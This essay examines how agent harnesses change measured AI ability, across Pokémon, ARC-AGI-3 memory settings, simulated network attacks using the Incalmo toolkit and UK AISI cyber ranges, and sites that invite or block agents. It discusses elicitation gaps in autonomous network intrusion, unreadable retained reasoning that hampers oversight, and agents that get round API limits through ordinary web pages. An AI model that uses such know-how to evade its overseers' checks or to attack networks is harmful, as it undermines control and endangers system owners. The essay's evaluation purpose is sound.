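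Gemini needed the text because it could hardly read the Game Boy's screen. Zhang removed the images for part of the game, and Gemini played about as well as before. The screenshots showed what a human player would see, but they gave Gemini little usable information beyond the text.

Agents still relied heavily on their harnesses at the end of 2025. Karten and colleagues ran a contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which agents raced to beat the first gym leader in *Pokémon Emerald*. No leading model made much progress without an elaborate harness. In the organisers' harness, Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for an average human player.

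Claude took another year to finish Red. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon*, a post by people who followed the stream, describes where the later models got stuck. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building looking for a key card that was lying on the floor. The harness put a small text label on such objects, but this did little to help because the model treated items on the ground as worthless and usually ignored them.

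Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave, in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. It had to push boulders onto floor switches, and according to the post, it couldn't see the switches. But a viewer who commented on the post remembered Opus 4.6 often noticing that the tile looked unusual and dismissing it as decoration. By this viewer's account, it had once written down what a switch looked like, but later deleted the note while tidying its memory files. If so, Opus 4.6 was stuck partly because of poor record-keeping, not just poor vision.

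For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for saving screenshots. Zooming adds no Shannon information, so an ideal agent wouldn't need it. Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming, and it finished the game in May 2026. The harness also let Claude press more buttons in one turn than before, and it is unclear how the older models would have done with the new harness.

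Hershey had also removed hints for understanding the images and a second copy of Claude that reviewed the first one's play. By then Gemini had finished Blue without its text map, its ready-made helpers or its data about which tiles it could walk on, though it could still write programs to find its way.

### FireRed from screenshots alone

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game's state. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even when their harnesses gave them helpful tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol also finished FireRed in a vision-only harness.

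Anthropic published neither the harness nor the number of steps for its vision-only Pokémon run, so the blogger qingze built a harness to match the description (*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*). At each turn, the harness sent Fable 5 one screenshot and the model's own notes, and the model could press buttons and rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the model also wrote a summary that replaced the earlier history. Fable 5 won the first of eight badges after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. This was a single run and covered only one badge, but it shows that the model could get through towns, a forest and a gym with no text from the game's memory.

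The logs also show that Fable 5 already knew the game. Its instructions were not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but 141 turns before "Oak's Parcel" appeared, it wrote in its notes that it would have to collect that item. It then tried *Pokémon Crystal* in the same harness. That game is set in a region it seemed to know only in outline, and after 763 turns and several restarts, it still hadn't got past one early stretch of road.

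Removing the map from the harness didn't remove the model's knowledge of the game, because the model had effectively read the walkthrough during training. A harness designer can't remove what a model learned in training and can't reliably forbid its use either, as qingze found.

Less capable models still struggle with this kind of game. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), three proprietary models with vision reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 stalled soon after the start. Opus 5 was the fastest of the three and took about four times as many frames as the human record.

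### Puzzle games without instructions

Models cannot have memorised the private games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The benchmark has 135 games, of which 25 are public and the rest private, according to the Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The private games include a semi-private set of 55, which the Foundation uses to test leading models.

The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules that the player has to discover in earlier ones. The Foundation kept only games that at least two of ten human testers could finish on their first attempt. In March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%.

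The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. For one level it is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is a human baseline for the same level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A level that the agent doesn't finish counts as zero, and later levels count for more than earlier ones. An agent that keeps forgetting what it has learned therefore loses in two ways, because it finishes fewer levels and wastes actions on those it does finish.

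*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that a harness can present the grid as an image, symbols, a list of objects or a list of changes since the last move. The official harness sends text, so the models didn't have to read pixels, but they were still scoring close to zero.

### How the original harness lost the agent's memory

Current models reason privately before they answer. Suppose that on its twelfth move, a model works out that the third key rotates a block, which has to match a pattern in the corner. It plans its next five moves and then outputs a single action, perhaps with a short comment. The original ARC-AGI-3 harness kept the action and the comment but discarded the reasoning. On the thirteenth move, the model could see what it had done but not why, so it had to work out the game again.

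The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 frames. In a long game, the agent could no longer see the early moves from which it had learned what the keys did.

OpenAI replaced both parts of this arrangement, using retained reasoning and compaction. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the record and returns it to the model on later turns. When the record grows too long, compaction summarises the history and the agent continues from the summary, so it loses detail but can keep the main findings from the start of the game.

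Discarding the reasoning and dropping old messages are different kinds of limit. An agent's reasoning comes from what it has already seen and done, so an ideal agent could reproduce it from the history without effort. Discarding it is therefore a presentation limit, though it places a heavy burden on an actual model. Dropping old messages removes observations that the agent can't recover from the record. It could repeat the old moves to see their effects again, but the extra actions would lower its score.

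On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. With both settings on, it also used about a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch at every move. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games. It didn't publish separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

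### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

A stronger OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, gave a more detailed comparison in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its results on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features of the model's developer, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts:

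| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

ARC Prize's summary reports Astra's best score in each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%. Astra got the first score at max effort and the second at high effort, so the two results differ in effort as well as harness. At equal effort, the scores in the two harnesses differ by 35.9 points at max and 45.1 points at high.

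With its memory intact, Astra did almost equally well at every level of effort. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences in the Provider Adapter column could be chance. Effort mattered much more in the Standard harness. An agent that thinks harder at each move can work out some of the lost information again, and it may also write better notes. At max effort this made up for much of the loss, but Astra's score was still more than a third lower than with its memory intact.

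The bottom row is odd because Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize does not explain this. It may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and denser than those of other models. Astra invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves remained in a plan. One entry listed, in order, three changes to make to two mechanisms identified by colour. Even so, the notes alone were a poor substitute for the full reasoning.

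The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper. At low effort, the semi-private set cost about $38,000 in the Standard harness and $21,000 with the adapter. On the games it solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Discarding a model's earlier reasoning to save space can therefore increase the total cost, because the model has to generate the same reasoning again.

### Which harness measures the model

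OpenAI argues that a benchmark never measures a model alone, because someone has to choose the settings and the harness. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and keeps that reasoning in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test that deletes it measures the model under conditions most users never encounter. OpenAI recommends comparing models under the settings closest to real use. The company has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's diagnosis.

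ARC Prize wants to know how models cope with new problems they haven't been prepared for. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and all the information it needs to solve the games. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions by deciding for itself what to write down. A common interface also makes companies easier to compare.

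François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made a partial concession when OpenAI published its results. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies raise a parity problem, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

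The headline scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 need the labels because they come from different tests and don't establish which model plays better. Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games in OpenAI's harness. Opus 5's 30.2%, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) called a record in July, comes from ARC Prize's own test. Even in the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but only 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which uses the semi-private games.

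The two organisations also disagreed about why models failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had examined 160 replays and attributed the failures to the models. The models noticed what a key did but did not form a theory of the game from this, and after winning a level they often failed to use what they had learned. An agent that loses its reasoning after every move could easily fail in the same way.

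Memory does not explain all of it, however. In one game, Opus 4.7 won the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, carried the theory into the second level and never recovered. A better memory would have preserved the mistake. An early run of qingze's Pokémon harness went wrong in a similar way. A small model wrote in its notes that every direction of movement failed, then relied on the note over the screen for more than 1,800 turns.

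For a safety evaluator, the Provider Adapter score is the better guide to what a model could do in use. Someone who tested Astra only in the Standard harness at low effort would have underestimated it by at least 80 points, an elicitation gap far larger than those seen with coding agents. But the Standard harness is useful for oversight because it measures how well an agent works when everything it carries forward is in notes that people can read. The Provider Adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. Requiring readable memory would have lowered Astra's score by about 36 points at max effort.

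By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra needed the Provider Adapter to reach its score. The choice of harness still mattered, even as models improved.

### Tools that agents build for themselves

ARC Prize has a stronger case against harnesses built specifically for its games. Before the launch, it hired researchers to write general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the others. In a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

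*ARC-AGI-3* presents this as a contrast between familiar and unfamiliar games, although TR87 is not one of the three games it names as the researchers' starting point. With the same harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on TR87 and zero on BP35. An evaluator who tried only BP35 would have concluded that the harness made no difference. The TR87 score also shows that Opus 4.6 could handle the grid format and the controls once it had a suitable strategy.

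Later systems did better. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system had raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the 30% is for the semi-private games and the 100% for the public ones, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Even so, a richer harness almost certainly let Opus 5 finish games that it failed in a plain one.

More help from the designer doesn't always improve an agent's play. The winner of ARC Prize's first competition round, in June 2026, used a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, that played by writing and running Python. Its developers, Tufa Labs, told ARC Prize that their handmade tools hurt the model, which did better when it could improvise. The harness also dropped its oldest messages to keep the game going. The third-placed entry had its best run with all its optional components switched off.

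*Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a study of another small Qwen model on these games, suggests why extra help can fail. A change to the harness can correct the model's next response without helping it finish more levels. Added descriptions take up space in the context window, added checks use computation, and extra exploration lowers the score.

A capable agent that can run programs needs less of this help because it can make its own. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code. For each game, Astra wrote programs that turned the board into data, modelled the rules and searched for a sequence of moves. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added separate programs for combat and moving patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize saw no sign that Astra tried to break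 out of the sandbox.

Withholding a convenient tool does little to restrict an agent that can program. In 2025, Zhang had to give Gemini a pathfinder. By 2026, leaving out the pathfinder but letting the agent run code would have delayed Astra only until it wrote its own. Similarly, a model that can turn a board into data itself has little need for a harness that does it.

Taking away memory was more effective. Astra was a leading model with all the information needed to solve the games, and it kept excellent notes, yet it lost more than a third of its score. By contrast, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still finished FireRed when given raw screenshots. This doesn't make removing memory a good safety measure in general, because it would hinder any long piece of legitimate work. Astra's scores in the Standard harness also suggest that an agent can overcome part of the loss by thinking harder. And removing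 memory works only if the agent has nowhere else to store what it learns. In PRO-LONG, Astra kept lasting notes alongside its programs, so deleting old messages from the record would not have deleted those notes.

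## Simulated network attacks with and without a toolkit

Developers want their models to fix software and play games well, so a harness that holds an agent back at those tasks is a bad harness. But most people would like to limit agents' ability to break into computer networks, and here a poor interface might do some good. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic had several models attack simulated networks, both from an ordinary command line and through a toolkit called Incalmo. Because they used the same models and networks and changed only the interface, this is the closest test so far of whether an interface can hold back a dangerous ability.

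An attack on a company's network usually takes many steps on many machines. In 2017, intruders at the credit-reporting company Equifax started from two web servers and copied personal data from 48 databases. An agent attempting a similar attack has to keep track of what it has learned from each machine, decide where to go next and get its commands right.

### How Incalmo divides the work

At a command line, the model picks each goal, works out the commands and reads their raw output. With Incalmo, the model only picks the goal, by choosing one of five kinds of high-level task and naming the part of the network it applies to. Separate software, which contains no language model, carries out the task. Another program stores what the agent has found out about the network, and a third works out which routes are still open. The model can query both of these programs instead of searching through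 a long transcript.

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (*Incalmo*, 2025) designed the toolkit after studying why command-line agents failed. The agents pursued goals unrelated to the attack, made mistakes in their commands and filled their context windows with output. The best of these agents carried out only 1% to 30% of the tasks it needed to, depending on the model.

In principle, an agent with a command line can do anything it could do with Incalmo, because it can run the same kinds of program and write any that are missing. The lack of a toolkit is therefore a presentation limit, though a severe one for a model that keeps getting its commands wrong.

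### Ten networks, then forty

The first experiment used six models and ten networks of 25 to 50 machines, including copies of the Equifax breach and of an attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. Anthropic reported that no model completed an attack on any network without Incalmo. Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied one file from one network, and the other five models copied none. With Incalmo, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more. Anthropic included the partial successes when it said that models succeeded on nine of ten networks.

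The models worked without human help once they had been told about the toolkit, the scenario and the goal. But the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and the networks had publicly known weaknesses and no defenders. Anthropic noted that an attacker would need to add new tools to threaten real networks.

The later version of the study used 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines. The agent's goal was to copy key data in ten of them and to take control of key machines in the other thirty. Singer and colleagues gave Sonnet 4 to both Incalmo and its best rival, which was a command line with instructions written with the help of a security expert. Each system had five trials per network, with a limit of 75 minutes per trial. These are the numbers of networks on which each reached a given standard:

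| Standard | Incalmo | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| At least one key asset in at least one trial | 37 | 3 |
| At least one key asset in every trial | 28 | 0 |
| At least half the key assets, over all trials | 21 | 0 |
| Every key asset, over all trials | 9 | 0 |

Singer and colleagues counted the first row as success, which is generous because an agent needs to get an asset in only one of five trials. An agent with probability p of getting an asset in each trial would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which is 67% when p is 20%. But the standard helped both systems, and Incalmo got at least one asset in all five trials on 28 networks. Its successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each.

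Singer and colleagues tested different models and versions of the toolkit on ten of the networks. With the complete toolkit, each of ten models succeeded on six to nine of them. Haiku 3.5, a small model, took every database in the Equifax simulation, where Sonnet 4, working from the command line, had taken a single file. When the models could not query the two record-keeping programs, they succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

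The most informative change replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 smaller ones. These mirror the steps from which Incalmo builds its high-level tasks, so an ideal agent could have combined them to do everything the original tasks did. But all ten models failed on all ten networks because they could not assemble the smaller tasks into an attack.

Ready-made actions alone were not enough either. Singer and colleagues tried Caldera, an automated attack tool with a library of more than 1,000 actions and no language model, and it made little progress. The models were apparently useful for choosing what to do next, as long as something else handled the details.

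### A newer model at the command line

Anthropic's January 2026 update, *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a command line and freely available tools, took all the personal data in the Equifax simulation in two of five trials. Sonnet 3.5, released a little over a year before Sonnet 4.5, had failed in all five trials without Incalmo. Sonnet 4.5 still made no progress without Incalmo on five of the update's nine networks.

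The difference between the two models could be luck, because each had only five trials, and a model with a 40% chance of success would fail all five about 8% of the time. The way Sonnet 4.5 succeeded makes luck a less likely explanation. Anthropic reports that it immediately recognised a publicised weakness and wrote the code to exploit it without looking anything up. Incalmo's software had done this part of the work for earlier models.

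The Equifax breach is also famous, and Sonnet 4.5 may have learned about it in training, as Fable 5 had learned about Pokémon. That would help explain why it didn't need the toolkit there but did on most of the other networks.

When models stopped needing the toolkit also depends on how success is defined. The 40-network study had already counted Sonnet 4's single file as a success, whereas Anthropic's update required all the data.

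### Harder networks in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, runs similar experiments on what it calls cyber ranges. Its first corporate range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, after models had completed both. These are the numbers of runs in which models completed each range:

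| Published | Model | Range | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
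| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newer version's results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which notes that a model can improve noticeably between releases.

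The first two ranges were weakly defended, and their designers had planted a route for the agent to find. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and it has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it without human help in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

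The models started from a standard machine for security testing and received an objective but no plan. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6 Astra had done much the same in ARC Prize's puzzle games. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had expected the range to remain challenging for some time.

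AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so they don't measure what a member of the public could do with the released product. Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks, and it had no defender to respond to the intrusion or set decoys for the agent. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, suggests that evading detection and breaking into fully hardened targets remain difficult. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all of Irregular's network attack simulations, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 94%. But on tests of evading detection they scored only 52% and 51%, and GPT-6 Astra did not break into any fully hardened target.

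In the Zero Energy range, a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. The models still had no login details, but they had something like the access of an attacker already inside the network. The planned access limit was not in force, even though AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range and experts had reviewed its security.

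Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the frontier. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. On shorter cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind. A full run on the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

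### What a weak harness hides

Between Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the lack of a toolkit limited what a model could do to the simulated Equifax network. For about a year, someone with a leading Claude model and a command line would probably have failed to take all the data. On other networks the limit lasted longer. The limit protected only against people who had no better harness than a command line. Singer and colleagues built a better one during that year, then published its code.

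Attackers now use toolkits too. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used agent frameworks that others had written for legitimate security testing, often with cheap open models. The agency said that the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But the attacks did become faster, cheaper and more persistent, as one would expect when a toolkit removes a presentation limit.

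Suppose a developer had decided to release Sonnet 3.5 only if it could not carry out a network attack. Tested at a command line, the model would have met this condition, since it copied only one file from one of ten networks. With Incalmo, every model that Singer and colleagues tested, including Sonnet 3.5, succeeded on at least six of the ten networks by their standard. This difference is an elicitation gap, and it could have changed the developer's decision.

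GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy may not reflect its full ability either. Thesis9 reports that AISI thought the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, and called the test results "a floor, not a ceiling". The token budget affects results in much the same way as the tools do. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper on its first two ranges, compared seven models at different budgets. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau.

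One objection is that a strong toolkit can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Incalmo's tools suited its ten networks, and ten very different models each succeeded on six to nine of them, so much of the ability evidently came from the toolkit. If Haiku 3.5 can attack a network with Incalmo, withholding a stronger model from the public prevents little harm on networks of that kind. Testing models only with the toolkit would also make it hard to tell which of two was more capable.

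A simple harness is useful for comparing models. AISI deliberately uses one for its shorter tasks, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, so that results remain comparable over time. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. To judge whether a model is safe to release, however, a tester needs the best tools that an attacker could plausibly have. Since 2025, those tools have included something like Incalmo for attacks on networks with known weaknesses.

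A toolkit can also help a tester find out why a model fails. AISI notes that when an agent stalls on a range, its progress doesn't show whether it lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Singer and colleagues separated the two by handing parts of the toolkit's work back to a model. Sonnet 3.5 planned attacks on three networks and also carried out some or all of the five kinds of task itself, with at most ten interactions per task. When it did all five kinds, it failed on all three networks. When it did only one kind and the software did the rest, whether it succeeded on all three depended on the kind. A tester who repeats this with each new model can see how much of the toolkit the model still needs, and may get some warning before a model needs none of it.

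## Websites that agents can read and websites that keep them out

In the earlier cases, whoever limited the agent also controlled its harness. ARC Prize could discard a model's reasoning because its own software sent the model each frame of the game. But visitors to a website bring their own models and harnesses, so the owner can change only the site itself, which also has to work for people. Some owners are making their pages easier for agents to use, while others are trying to keep agents away.

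### Source code, outline or picture

A website sends source code to the browser, which draws the page from it. An agent's harness can give the model the source code, a screenshot of the page, or the accessibility tree. The accessibility tree is a text outline of the page that browsers make for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people.

Suppose a shop's page has a button that puts a kettle in the basket. In the source code, the button is an element nested several layers deep, with attributes for its style and the script it runs. In the accessibility tree, it is one line with the word "button" and the label "Add to basket". In a screenshot, it is a coloured rectangle, and the agent has to give the coordinates of the point to click.

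A page's source code can be very long, and most of it has nothing to do with the task. The accessibility tree is much shorter, but it depends on the site's labels. If a button is a picture of a basket with no label, the agent learns only that there is a button. A screenshot shows the picture, greyed-out buttons and red warnings, but the agent has to read small print and click precisely.

An ideal agent with all the source code, including styles, scripts and images, could draw the page and make the outline, so the screenshot and the outline are both garblings of the full source. Neither is a garbling of the other, because the outline can contain labels that the page doesn't display, and the screenshot shows colours and positions that the outline leaves out. Which is better for an actual agent depends on what that agent can read.

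Whichever format the harness uses, the shop has the same kettles and the same button, so a poor format is a presentation limit.

This limit was large in 2023 and 2024. WebArena, a benchmark released in 2023, has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. Its best agent, which used GPT-4 with the accessibility tree, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. OSWorld, released in 2024, has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, of which people completed 72.36%. GPT-4 completed 12.24% with the accessibility tree, but GPT-4V, which could take images, completed only 5.26% from screenshots. Giving GPT-4V both the screenshots and the tree raised its score to 12.17%, so nearly all the benefit came from the text.

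Two years later, models no longer needed the text. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Its predecessor GPT-5.2 had scored 47.3%. GPT-5.4's lead of under three points over the human score of about 72% doesn't mean much, because the human score comes from students doing the original tasks for the first time. The rise from 5% is meaningful, and it matches what happened in Pokémon, which models also learned to play from raw screenshots.

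Early agents were weak partly because developers trained them to copy recordings of people. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that use graphical interfaces, explains why this works poorly on long tasks, which often take 50 to 200 steps. If an agent makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, it makes about Hε mistakes over H steps. The damage can grow much faster, in proportion to H²ε, because one wrong click can take the agent to a page that no recording covers, where it is more likely to go wrong again. Recordings also go out of date whenever a site changes its layout. Reinforcement learning lets an agent practise on live software and rewards it for finishing the task, so it can learn to recover from mistakes. Redesigning a site could once confuse agents by accident, but that protection is probably weaker now.

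The benchmarks don't measure how well agents handle sites that try to block them. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* mentions in passing that tasks on live websites change in difficulty as more sites add CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs. WebArena hosts its own copies of sites, which keeps the test stable but leaves out these obstacles.

### A shop rebuilt for agents

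A site owner who wants agents as customers can add structured markup to the site's ordinary pages. These machine-readable labels can, for example, identify a number as a price in dollars. The owner can also offer a separate programming interface (API) that lets a program look up a price or place an order without loading the page.

*Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (Elnaffar and Rashidi, 2026) tested the first approach by building two versions of the same shop. Both had the same products, prices, stock and checkout. The ordinary version kept its product data inside a script. The agent-ready version also published the data in structured files, labelled more of its buttons and fields, and attached product names and stock levels to the buttons. It also had pages of supporting evidence and dates showing when information was valid.

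Three models attempted five tasks, ten times each on each version, which makes 300 runs. All of them used browser-use, an open-source harness, and had at most 30 steps. Two people graded each run as a pass, a partial success or a failure. A partial success meant that the agent had achieved the main goal but with a flaw, such as an incomplete answer:

| Model | Passes, ordinary shop | Passes, agent-ready shop | Passes and partial successes, ordinary shop | Passes and partial successes, agent-ready shop |
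|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 86% | 68% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 88% | 74% | 92% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 64% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

Overall, the agents passed 134 of 150 runs in the agent-ready shop and 74 of 150 in the ordinary one. They also needed fewer steps in the agent-ready shop, averaging 6.49 compared with 9.31. The gains were largest for extracting product details, where the pass rate rose from 23.3% to 100%, and for comparing products. On the simplest task, a question about shop policy, the pass rate rose by only 6.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

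However, the two shops did not contain quite the same information. The extra evidence and dates were new content, and the graders marked agents down for giving too little evidence. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving agents more information rather than making the same information easier to read. Ten runs of one task with the same model and reduced randomness are also very similar, so the 300 runs give less certainty than 300 independent runs would.

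Grok 4 Fast, the best of the three models, achieved the main goal in 46 of 50 runs in the ordinary shop and 48 of 50 in the other. The poor markup made its answers less complete but rarely kept it from achieving the goal. Leaving a page badly labelled would therefore not have kept Grok 4 Fast out, and all three models are well behind those of late 2026.

### Where a programming interface can stop an agent

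The second approach, a separate interface for programs, has interested lawyers because it could also restrain agents. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, who teach law and computer science respectively at the Georgia Institute of Technology, make the fullest case for using it this way in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026). They are responding to scholars such as Jonathan Zittrain, who fear that an agent given a vague order might run up enormous bills or do something worse.

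The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as an estate agent or a company's buyer. It disciplines them with penalties, which have no effect on software. Desai and Riedl therefore use the law as a list of harms to prevent and look to engineering for ways to prevent them. They rely on the fact that an agent acts by calling other programs, each of which does only what its API allows. The program returns an error if a request is in the wrong form or lacks valid credentials.

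In their example, a historian named Marla asks an agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book, which two rival sellers' automatic pricing has driven up to $24 million. It sends an order to the shop's API with Marla's card details. The shop's program then calls the card company's API, which declines the charge because it exceeds her credit limit. The agent reports that it tried and failed to buy the book. A cheaper purchase might go through, but Marla can ask her bank for an alert on anything over $250 and can dispute the charge afterwards.

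Desai and Riedl also argue that companies have an incentive to build careful agents, because shops and banks will refuse requests from a company whose agent causes many disputed payments. More generally, they say an agent can't buy anything, even two pints of blueberries, without the seller's cooperation.

The argument is right about the card company. A credit limit is an access limit, and it applies however the order reaches the shop. But it is a loose limit, because Marla's card would still cover a mistaken $900 order, and she would get her money back only if she noticed the charge, disputed it, and the bank agreed.

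The claim about the seller's cooperation is weaker, because an agent can use the page made for people. Hu and colleagues give this as the main reason for building agents that work from screenshots. Many programs in finance, health care and industry have no API, and an agent that can see the screen and move the mouse can operate anything that a person can. If a shop offered an API that allowed searching but not buying, that would be an access limit for an agent confined to the API, but an agent with a browser could open the ordinary checkout.

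Desai and Riedl could reply that a browser also works through an API. One of their first examples is a browser that sends a properly formatted request and receives a page. In this broad sense, the shop's server cooperates with every visitor, since it answers each request. But it has to answer to serve its human customers. It can refuse an agent only if it can tell the agent from a person, so the restraint that Desai and Riedl describe depends on that ability.

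Two examples in the paper's own footnotes count against its claim that online middlemen need the seller's agreement. As evidence for the claim, the paper cites a $25 million settlement by Grubhub, a food-delivery company accused of causing delays and complaints by listing restaurants without their permission. Another footnote cites a January 2026 news report that retailers had objected to an Amazon shopping tool because they didn't want their websites scraped. In both cases the middleman seems to have gone ahead first and faced the objections later.

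A shop can still encourage agents to use its API, even if it cannot force them to. An API is usually quicker and more reliable than a page full of pictures, so a company with an honest shopping agent has good reason to use it and accept its conditions, such as spending limits or a duty to identify the agent. Someone who wants an agent to do what the API forbids can send it to the ordinary web pages instead, so the shop has to guard those too.

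### CAPTCHAs and the people they shut out

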